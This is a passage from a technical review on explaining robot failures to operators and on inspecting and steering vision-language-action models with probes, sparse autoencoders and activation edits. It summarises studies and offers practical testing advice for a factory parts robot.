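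HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases, but each situation had a single main cause, which suits a system that consults only one explainer. If the parts robot drops a bracket and a missing check lets it drive on, the explanation for either component covers only one of the two causes. If the robot arrived empty-handed after every step had reported success, the selector would have to rely on the wording of the question, which is how it made its one mistake. Someone asked why the robot had not gone to the living room, and the selector chose the navigation explainer, although the planner had left out that step. The reply, that the robot did not have enough information, was wrong but at least harmless.

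### Asking why the arm has stopped

After a protective stop, the operator mainly wants to know how to get the robot working again. In *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) propose answering the operator's questions from a record of the robot's safety decisions. At each decision, the robot records the state of the person, the robot and the surroundings, the safety limits in force, which of them the situation violates, and the behaviour it chose.

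Suppose the parts robot's arm stops because somebody is 1.4 m away. At full speed its protective distance is 2.0 m, and at half speed about 1.7 m (the dialogue is illustrative):

| Question | What the software does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you stop?" | Looks up the violated limit | "You were 1.4 m away. The minimum is 2.0 m." |
| "Why didn't you just slow down?" | Checks the slower motion against the limits | "At half speed, the minimum would still be 1.7 m." |
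| "What if I step back a metre?" | Copies the recorded state, changes the distance to 2.4 m and checks the same limits again | "The arm could then move at full speed." |

The operator can propose a different position but not a different limit. The last answer is also only a prediction, so when the operator steps back, the safety controller still has to measure the distance before it lets the arm move. The dialogue software should be able to read the safety controller's data but not write to the controller.

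In the paper's main example, a robot carrying a steel beam pauses because a forklift blocks its view. A worker asks about guiding it past by hand. The robot replies that it can follow if the worker stays within a metre of its right side, and it changes mode when the worker agrees. The conversation then controls the robot as well as explaining its behaviour. Elsewhere in the paper, the robot stops when a worker comes within 1.5 metres, so a real system would need a certified rule for when hand guidance may replace the distance limit. Xu and colleagues have a simple rule-based prototype and a simulated example, but have not yet tested either with users.

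### Language models that read the logs

The causal search cannot process everyday language, so a language model might translate the operator's question into the form "Why A and not B?" and then put the search result into ordinary words. Many systems also use the language model to find the cause.

Scheltinga's *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* traces how ROS systems came to explain robots' actions. An early system used fixed rules and could answer two questions. If the robot had moved further from its goal and an obstacle was near, the system explained that the robot had changed its path because of the obstacle. This was a guess based on two measurements, since the planner might have changed the path for another reason.

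Later systems put the question and the log messages into a language model's prompt, so operators can ask any question. A long log may not fit, so some systems first search it for the messages closest in meaning to the question. If the operator asks the parts robot "Why did you come back with nothing?", the search may return "Drive to bench finished" and miss "Grasp finished, gap 0 mm". The language model then has no evidence about the grasp, but it can still give a plausible explanation that may be wrong, such as that the bin was empty.

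Too much information can also lead to invented reasons, as happened with the merged answers in the HEXAR experiment. A model can name a real variable but take its value from the wrong moment. In the memory exercise, when DeepSeek gave several reasons and named a valid variable, it gave the correct recorded value only about a fifth of the time.

In a thesis, Scheltinga gave a small language model, Mistral 7B, additional training on most of a dataset about a simulated robot driving between waypoints. The dataset contained 75 recordings of the robot and 900 questions with answers that GPT-4o wrote and Scheltinga checked. Such training can teach a model to interpret familiar messages, but it cannot recover a cause that the robot never logged.

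A simple program can catch some fabrications by checking every variable named in an answer against the list of real ones. It would have flagged nearly all of phi4's answers, but it would accept a real variable that was unrelated to the failure. It is safer to use the causal search to find the reasons and the language model only to phrase them, with the relevant log lines printed underneath.

### Can people choose the right repair?

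Das and colleagues used a simulated kitchen robot to test which information helps people without robotics training understand a robot's failures. Seventy online participants had to identify the cause of each failure and suggest a solution. They first saw six failures with no explanation, then twelve more with one of five treatments. One group still got no explanation. The others learned which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"), and some also learned the reason ("because the object is hidden from view"), the last step the robot had completed, or both.

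People who were told why an action failed improved significantly more at identifying causes than people who were told only which action had failed or got no explanation. They also improved more at choosing solutions than people who got no explanation. Giving both the reason and the last completed step worked best, especially for internal faults that the pictures didn't show. The results for solutions are more informative, because someone who has been told that the object is hidden has little need to work out the cause.

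In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network generated the explanations for an office it had not seen in training. The researchers trained ten versions of the network, which got an average of 82% of explanations exactly right, and used the best one. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with hand-written ones. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The improvement in choosing solutions, compared with no explanation, fell just short of statistical significance.

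LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, had 186 people watch videos of a real robot that was supposed to put a screw into a tray. It failed every time. In one version, it announced only that it could not complete its task. In another, it named the failed action, for example that it could not pick the screw because it was not able to detect one. In the third, the robot continuously checked its assumptions, such as that the bin contained screws, and reported the one that was false. Each participant saw all three versions, each with a different failure, and chose the cause from a list:

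| True cause | Correct with no reason given | Correct with the failed action | Correct with the false assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Somebody had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

A true statement can mislead. When the bin was empty and the robot said it was not able to detect a screw, 52% of participants concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot could not see them, compared with 5% when the robot gave no reason. If the parts robot's screen showed "Could not locate part", many operators would probably clean the lens before looking into the bin.

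The robot that checked its assumptions also spoke up earlier, so the study cannot separate the benefit of giving a better reason from the benefit of speaking earlier.

Explanations can also contradict themselves. *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures* (Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 74 people watched a robot fail at three household tasks and then received an explanation that combined speech, a picture of what the robot had detected and a list of its planned steps. In some cases the speech contradicted the picture. For example, the robot said it could not find the television, but the picture showed that it had detected it. In other cases the speech and picture were unrelated, or they matched.

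The version of the explanation did not significantly affect whether people thought something had gone wrong. It did affect whether they considered the explanation sufficient and correct, though the associations were modest (0.28 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1). The preliminary analysis suggests that contradictions between the words and the picture had the largest effect on perceived correctness. Noticing a contradiction can be useful because it warns the operator that at least one of the two is wrong. Engineers can avoid many contradictions by generating both from the same recorded moment.

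These results are better evidence about operators than about technicians, because none of the studies reports having trained robot technicians among its participants. Das and colleagues excluded people who got everything right at the start. In the screw study, 55 of the 186 participants considered themselves experienced with robots, and about ten of the 74 people in the contradiction study were roboticists.

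### How much to explain

In *When to Explain* (2026), Love, Bermejo and colleagues had eight people with an average age of 82 try out a robot that fetches objects at home. Each person took part in five trials, in which the robot explained its plans, progress and results in different ways. The robot failed to grasp the object in one trial, and something blocked its path in another.

The participants mostly wanted the robot to fetch the object quickly and say little. After a failure, they wanted to know more so that they could fix the problem, for example by clearing away an obstacle. Six of the eight later took part in two group discussions, and their preferences had changed. One group favoured longer explanations, partly for the company, while the other wanted the shortest possible explanations or none, even after a failure.

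Love and colleagues conclude that such preferences depend on the situation in which people are asked about them. For example, the robot was slow, and talking made it seem slower. A study of eight older volunteers cannot establish what factory operators need, but operators who have watched a robot make many deliveries are unlikely to want it to describe each new one.

The right length also depends on what somebody already knows. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, store the facts that a robot has explained to each user and estimate the probability that the user still remembers them:

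*P* = e^(−*λt*)

Here *t* is the time since the explanation and *λ* is how quickly the user forgets. If *λ* is 0.1 per week, the probability is 90% after one week and 67% after four, so the robot would explain more the second time if a month had passed. The most successful version wrote a full explanation and then shortened it. The tests used invented conversations, with no participants.

Language models' ratings may be a poor guide to how long an explanation should be. Scheltinga had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation in three lengths for experts and non-experts, and three language models rated the results. They rated the long versions most suitable for non-experts, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.5 for the short ones. However, language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, as Scheltinga points out, and the people with a robot in their living room mostly asked for shorter explanations.

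### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An engineer can test the parts robot's explanations by changing one thing at a time and repeating the run, either on the robot or by feeding recorded data to its task layer:

| Change | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The true cause | Empty the bin, then refill it and cover part of the lens | The explanation stays the same |
| The stated reason | Replay the run with a gap of 12 mm instead of 0 mm | The robot still does the same thing |
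| Something irrelevant | Repaint the bin or reword the question | The robot does the same thing, but the explanation changes |

The second test can be inconclusive when a failure has two causes, each sufficient on its own. If the bin is empty and the lens is dirty, correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure, although both are real causes. The engineer then has to change both together, as the causal search does when no single change is enough.

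### Testing whether people can use it

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. To test whether explanations help, a factory can stage failures and have operators choose the repair, or predict what the robot will do next, both with and without explanations. Half of the operators can start with explanations and the other half without, so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. The factory should include some wrong explanations on purpose, because even a good system will produce some. Operators need to know in advance that some explanations will be wrong, and the tests must not put anyone near a moving arm.

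The results might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| | Right repairs in 15 failures with a correct explanation | Right repairs in 5 failures with a wrong one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators on their own | 9 | 3 | 12 of 20 |
| Operators with explanations | 15 | 1 | 16 of 20 |

The explanations helped overall, but in the five failures with a wrong explanation, operators would have done better without one. In general, explanations improve the share of right repairs if

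*qa* + (1 − *q*)*w* > *b*

Here *q* is the share of explanations that are correct, *a* and *w* are how often people choose the right repair after a correct or a wrong explanation, and *b* is how often they choose it without one. In this example *a* is 100%, *w* is 20% and *b* is 60%, so the explanations must be correct more than half the time to help. If a wrong repair could damage the robot, the required share should be higher.

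### Unwarranted trust

A convincing explanation can also do harm by making people stop checking, and the screw study gives some grounds for this worry. Average trust in the robot was 3.7 out of 7 when it gave no reason, 4.1 when it named the failed action and 4.5 when it named the false assumption, although it never completed its task. Naming the failed action also raised people's confidence in their own diagnosis from 5.2 to 5.7, even though that explanation misled half of those who saw the empty bin.

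Scheltinga also asked 17 people with university training in robotics to compare original explanations with versions rewritten for experts. They did not rate the rewritten version as significantly more accurate on any of the five questions, but they rated it as significantly more reliable on two. Better wording may have increased trust without improving accuracy. This evidence is weak, since one or two of the 30 comparisons could easily have been significant by chance.

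Some of the extra trust is justified. A robot that correctly reports an empty bin has failed at its task but given people a good reason to believe its next report. People who get no explanation also form their own theories, and in the screw study most of these were wrong for two of the three failures. Fluent language does not always make explanations clearer or more trusted. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones from fixed templates.

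An operator's trust should fall when an explanation is wrong, and whether it does depends partly on how easily the operator can check the explanation. An operator can check "The bin is empty" by looking, but "A perception anomaly affected task execution" gives them nothing specific to check. For the missed grasp, the screen could show "No part in gripper. Gap 0 mm, expected 12 mm. Cause unknown. Check the bin and the lens." The operator can test every part of that message in a few seconds, and it includes no guess about the cause.

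## Inspecting a robot controlled by a neural network

Suppose the supplier of the parts robot replaces its whole task layer with a vision-language-action model (VLA), and the robot still sometimes arrives at the bench without a part. In a behaviour tree, the technician could look for the condition that let the robot leave the store. A VLA has no such written condition, and if training has produced an equivalent, it is spread over millions of unlabelled numbers.

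### From a picture to an action chunk

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe two common designs. One of them is the design of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Given a picture of the bin and the instruction "pick up the steel bracket", it works roughly like this:

1. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches, perhaps 256 of them, and turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers. Each word of the instruction becomes a list of the same length.
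2. The lists pass through 18 layers. Each layer updates the lists using information from one another, so the word "bracket" can affect how the network processes the patches that show one.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, has 50 lists of its own, one for each arm position in the action chunk. They start as random noise.
4. The action expert draws on the layers of the larger network and, over several passes, turns the noise into 50 arm positions.

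OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, is a single network that outputs each action as seven numbers. It predicts each number from 256 possible values, much as a language model predicts its next word.

For one picture and this instruction, the larger of π0.5's two networks computes almost 10 million numbers. A technician could record them all, but none has a label such as "position of the bracket" or "part held". There is also no clear boundary between recognising objects and choosing a motion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined which words and robot actions each neuron makes more likely. In both VLAs they studied, they found neurons linked to robot actions in every layer, including the earliest.

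### Reading a quantity with a linear probe

A linear probe is a formula that estimates one quantity, such as the height of the gripper, from the activations in a layer. It multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

estimate = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

To find the weights and the constant *b*, an engineer runs the VLA on recordings in which the height is known and picks the values that minimize the squared errors. The VLA doesn't change. The failure detector SAFE works similarly but estimates whether the run will fail.

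Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes on four VLAs, using recordings from simulated and real robots. They scored the probes' estimates with *R*², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. The probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00 for the gripper's position and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation. The probes were less accurate for the movement the VLA was about to command, and these scores were about a third lower on recordings from a real robot than on simulated ones.

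Reading the arm's position from inside the network is of limited use to a technician, because the joint encoders already supply it. Some VLAs also receive the measured position as an input, so its presence inside the network is unsurprising. A probe for the bracket's position would be more useful. If the probe's estimate were 3 cm to the left of the position measured with a ruler, the technician would suspect the camera or the network's use of the picture before suspecting the arm. But someone would first have to measure the bracket's position in many pictures to train the probe. The probe can also be wrong when the network is right, for example after a brighter lamp is fitted.

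### Splitting activations into features

An engineer has to choose what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder can turn up things nobody thought of. It is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations *h* as a list of features *z*, almost all of which are zero at any moment, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

*z* = TopK(*Ah* + *a*)

*ĥ* = *Bz* + *b*

TopK keeps only the largest values, and training adjusts *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. A single activation often contributes to many unrelated computations, so it is harder to label than a feature that is active in only a few situations.

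In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted each list of 4,096 activations from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, into 32,768 features, of which about 64 were active at a time. Researchers can label a language model's features by reading the texts that activate them. A VLA outputs motions, so Jin and colleagues looked for features that change at recurring events. They marked the points that best summarise the gripper's path, then grouped those with similar images, robot states and task progress. A feature that switches on whenever the gripper reaches a bowl might then be labelled "grasp", although the researchers concede that the meaning of individual features is still unclear.

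The method finds only events that can be detected from the gripper's path. Jin and colleagues say it would miss a slipping object, for example, and a slip is one of the likelier reasons for the parts robot's empty gripper.

The features can also leave out something the robot needs. OpenVLA completed 68% of its simulated tasks, but replacing the activations in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction cut success to about zero at three of the four layers tested and to 35% at the other. This happened even though the reconstructions captured 91% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations. OpenVLA chooses its actions from fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors build up as the robot moves. π0.5 tolerated the replacement much better, and its success rate stayed above 95%.

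But *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that averaging the 50 lists of π0.5's action expert before training an autoencoder cut success from 90% to 3%, even though the reconstruction error was again very small. Buyers of an inspection tool based on such features should ask how well the robot works when it runs on the reconstruction.

### Why a readable quantity may not matter

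A probe or an autoencoder shows what information the network contains. For example, a probe might detect a red sticker on a bin with perfect accuracy because it is visible to the camera, but the arm might reach for the same place if somebody peeled the sticker off. To find out whether the information affects the motion, someone has to change it and see what the arm does.

Grant and colleagues found a clear case of this with instructions. Their probes could tell what kind of instruction a VLA had received with more than 99% accuracy. Yet OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, completed 96% of runs without any instruction on a set of simulated tasks where the goal was largely clear from the scene. When the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

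The instruction mattered more when the same scene allowed several goals. In those scenes, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate without an instruction was only 12%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, failed all 500 runs without an instruction even on the tasks with an obvious goal, so the result for one VLA may not hold for another.

An intervention changes only chosen activations while the robot is operating. Its effect needs to be compared with that of a random change of the same size, because a large enough disturbance will spoil any motion.

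### Steering speed, height and choice of object

The 2025 study by Häon and colleagues was the first to steer vision-language-action models (VLAs) by holding the activity of selected neurons at a fixed value. They selected neurons that favour words such as "fast", "slow" or "up". In ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, fixing the "fast" neurons made the gripper move 28% farther on average than fixing the "slow" ones, although in some settings the difference was negligible.

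The researchers also tested the method with π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a real UR5 arm that carried soft toys. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons had almost no effect, perhaps because the robot was already moving high and fast compared with its training. The speed test is weaker evidence than the height test because in the speed test the arm always carried out the unmodified actions, and the researchers only calculated how far the modified ones would have moved it.

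Buurmeijer and colleagues used their probes to decide how large a change to make. If the estimate is outside the permitted range, their method adds the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

change = (limit − estimate) × *w* / |*w*|²

With only two activations, 1 and 2, and weights of 3 and 4, the probe would estimate a height of 11 cm. To lower the estimate to a limit of 10 cm, the activations change by −0.12 and −0.16, to 0.88 and 1.84. Only a test on the robot can show whether the gripper itself then stays below 10 cm.

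On a real arm controlled by π0.5, they tried to influence how the robot picked up a mug of coffee and which of two objects it chose. Each figure comes from 50 runs:

| Desired behaviour | No change | Different instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe-based change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the mug by its handle, not its rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
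| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large effects, and the method added only about 1% to the computing time. But the robot only had to pick up the object, not use the blender or the oven, and it still put a finger in the coffee about one time in four. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety. In a simulated test with a limit on lifting height, clipping the commanded motion also worked well, and an engineer can do that without looking inside the network.

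### When an edit breaks everything or nothing

Jin and colleagues switched off one feature at a time. Switching off a feature that had changed at recurring events reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68% to 49% on average, while switching off a randomly chosen active feature made no difference. No single feature mattered much in the larger of π0.5's networks, but switching off almost any highly ranked feature in the model's action expert stopped the robot from completing its tasks.

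Such a collapse shows that a feature matters, but not what it does. Removing it hurt other tasks about as much as the tasks the researchers had selected it for, so calling it the "grasp feature" would be misleading. A feature may also still matter when removing it has no effect. In Grant and colleagues' tests, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information.

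Smaller changes to features can reveal more than larger ones. Jin and colleagues made one feature 1.5 times as strong, and the simulated robot lifted a bowl 6 cm higher. Doing the same with another feature in a different task raised the lift by 7 cm. The robot completed its task in all 50 of these runs. However, they had picked one of the two features at random, so the results are only partly due to their event-based ranking.

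The researchers also tested a real Mobile ALOHA arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Weakening selected features in one layer made the arm stop farther from the correct chips, but the effects in earlier layers were noisy. They kept the changes small because a strong edit could make the arm lurch and endanger people nearby.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues made a much larger change. They recorded the activations in two late layers of the action expert while the robot did one task, then inserted them while the robot had a different scene in view and a different instruction. If the activations meant something like "pick up the cup", the robot should try to pick up a cup in the new scene. If they contained positions, the arm should repeat the old movement.

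In 1,968 simulated runs with π0.5, the arm followed the old task in 99.6% of cases where the two movements clearly differed. The figures for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, a model from Nvidia, were 52% and 57%, so the effect depends heavily on the model's design.

On a real UR10e arm controlled by π0.5, inserting the activations for stacking blocks made the robot stack blocks in all 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. Inserting the activations for the toy task when the instruction was to stack blocks worked in 18 of 26 runs. The robot never switched tasks without the insertion, and random changes of the same size made it switch once in 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs, and its gripper closed on the wrong block or on nothing.

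Grant and colleagues conclude that these VLAs learn movements tied to fixed positions, which would explain why they often fail when somebody moves an object by a few centimetres. The experiment shows that the late layers contain positions, but not that a VLA ignores where things are, since the inserted activations came from a scene in which the object was at the old position. Without the insertion, the same robot reached for the object in its new place. For the parts robot, nudging the bin and watching how the robot responds would be simpler and more informative.

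### Policies that write a plan first

Some VLAs output a short, readable text before they move, such as "Now I need to pick up the bracket". The arm may still do something other than what the text describes.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a VLA of this kind on simulated household tasks. On familiar tasks, its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up a tin of soup, but the robot picked up the cream cheese. A technician who relied on the written plan would have looked for the wrong fault.

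One remedy is to check an action before the robot carries it out. The vision-language-action model (VLA) proposes ten movement sequences for the same plan, and a simulator predicts the result of each. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot executes the first sequence that passes. This raised success on familiar tasks to between 94% and 97%. On new combinations of familiar skills, checking ten proposals instead of one improved success by 15%. When the camera angle and background changed, the robot still failed more than half the time, because the check can't help if all ten proposals are bad.

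All of these tests ran in simulation, where the software could predict each outcome with the same simulator that ran the test. A real robot would need a model of its surroundings accurate enough to predict whether the gripper will hit or miss. Checking ten proposals took about a third of a second. The researchers warn that the vision-language model makes mistakes about fine contact between gripper and object, which would include a gripper closing just beside a bracket.

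Even when the text and the action agree, the text may not have influenced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how the action came about, and points out that researchers have usually measured only whether text and action match. If the bin contains only brackets, a robot that writes "pick up the bracket" would probably pick one up even if it had written something else.

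An engineer can test whether the text controls the robot's movements by editing it. If the plan says "left bin" and the engineer changes it to "right bin", the arm should go right. If it still goes left, the text isn't controlling that movement. Wu and colleagues' check gives the text some influence, because the robot rejects movements that don't fit it. But a plan like "pick up the bracket" doesn't explain why the gripper closed 2 cm too far to the left.

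### One network or several layers

The supplier of the parts robot has to choose between one VLA for the whole delivery and a learned grasp inside a behaviour tree. Either version needs a separate safety controller, since none of the steering methods can guarantee a limit. The choice affects what happens in everyday situations:

| Situation | One VLA | Learned grasp in a behaviour tree |
|---|---|---|
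| The gripper misses the bracket | The robot may try again if its training included misses | "Part held?" fails and the second try starts |
| A sheet of packaging covers the bracket | The robot may move it aside without anyone having planned for this | The robot stops after two tries unless the grasp can deal with it |
| The technician asks which step is active | Somebody has to infer it from the video | The screen shows it |
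| The supplier updates the network | The whole delivery needs retesting | The grasp needs most of the retesting |
| The factory adds a different job | New recordings or just a new instruction may be enough | An engineer has to write a new tree |

The best argument for a single network is flexibility. Factories that make many products in small batches can't afford to have an engineer rewrite the steps for each one, a complaint Kube and colleagues found throughout the industrial literature. Written steps also limit what one part of the robot can pass to the next. If the camera software passes on only the bracket's position, the robot can't adjust its grasp for oil on the bracket's surface. A single network can also handle a sequence of steps, as the box-packing VLA did in the study of 96 robots.

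Layers are useful because a technician can test them separately. If the grasp works 99 times out of 100 on the bench but the robot often leaves without a part, the fault is probably in the tree or in where the robot parks. Some failures are still hard to trace to one layer. For example, a gripper that holds the bracket by one corner can pass the 12 mm check and then drop the bracket in the aisle, even though the grasp and the check may both have met their specifications.

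The layered version seems clearly better for the parts robot, because the task has five known steps and measuring the gap takes almost no effort. A single network is much more useful for an instruction like "tidy the bench", where nobody can write down the steps in advance.

### How the models score for industrial use

The survey by Kube and colleagues gives some idea of how far the models are from factory use. Its 149 criteria fall into 11 areas, and a model's score is the share of criteria that its published description meets. The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, scored 0.12, and the next four scored 0.11. These are the results for five of the areas:

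| Area | Models that meet at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 76% | 8.9% | 44% |
| Explainability and trust | 22% | 1.7% | 21% |
| Robustness and reliability | 17% | 1.6% | 29% |
| Real-time performance | 5% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Safety and compliance | 3% | 0.3% | 22% |

The scores are low partly because of what researchers choose to write about. A criterion counted as unmet unless the paper gave clear evidence for it. A paper about a new VLA has little reason to describe maintenance logs or a safety controller that the factory would add, so a complete robot built around the same model could score much higher.

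The grading language model agreed with a human expert on 96.6% of the decisions for three models. A grader that always answered "not met" would have reached 93%, because the expert found only 31 of the 447 criteria met. The language model wrongly accepted 1.9% of the criteria the expert found unmet and missed 23% of those the expert found met, so the scores are probably a little too low.

Kube and colleagues recommend layered systems, in which engineers can test planning, action generation, checking and safety limits independently. Two of the three authors work for Siemens, which sells factory automation. The scores are also weak evidence for this advice. Although the top-scoring model combines a VLA with a separate reasoning model, its lead comes mainly from adaptability, and it met none of the criteria for precision, real-time performance or cost and integration.

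### What a technician can do today

A technician can learn a good deal about a VLA without looking inside it, by changing its inputs:

| Task | Who can do it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Save the pictures, instruction, action chunks and network version | Technician | A recorder set up for the purpose |
| Move the bracket 10 cm, or blank out the instruction, and compare the motion | Technician | A clear area and an active safety controller |
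| Feed an edited picture to the VLA with the arm switched off | Technician, with a tool from the supplier | The saved pictures and the same network version |
| Read the position of the bracket from a probe | Technician, once an engineer has trained it | Access to the activations, and a new check after every update |
| Find and label features | Researcher | Many recorded runs and a lot of computing |
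| Steer a real arm by changing its activations | Researcher | Full access to the network, random comparisons and strict limits on strength |

Suppose the gripper closes beside the bracket on sunny afternoons. The technician can take a saved picture, paint over the reflection on the bin and have the VLA compute a new action chunk. If the planned grasp moves 3 cm towards the bracket, the reflection was at least part of the cause. A VLA that starts from random noise can produce different chunks from the same picture, so the technician should use the same noise for both pictures or run the VLA about 20 times on each.

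Probes will probably reach factories before the other internal methods because they need less data. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes to 50 runs per task in tests on a real arm, while Grant and colleagues needed more than 420,000 runs and trained over 520 autoencoders. Grant and colleagues' results are on a public website, Action Atlas, where anyone can browse the features and watch videos of their effects. The site covers research models, however, and Häon and colleagues found that a neuron's meaning can shift from one model or task to another. A supplier that trains a VLA further for its own robot therefore can't assume that the old labels still apply.

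Lack of access to the network may be a bigger obstacle than lack of skill. A supplier that keeps its network secret, or runs it on a remote computer, can prevent the factory from reading any activations. A factory that wants to use probes has to ask for that access in the contract.

The robot still needs to be repaired after the responsible feature is found. A technician can correct a faulty rule without changing the rest of the tree, but changing a feature to fix one grasp may affect many other movements. The supplier usually records more grasps in low sun and retrains the network, which can change the robot's behaviour in other situations.
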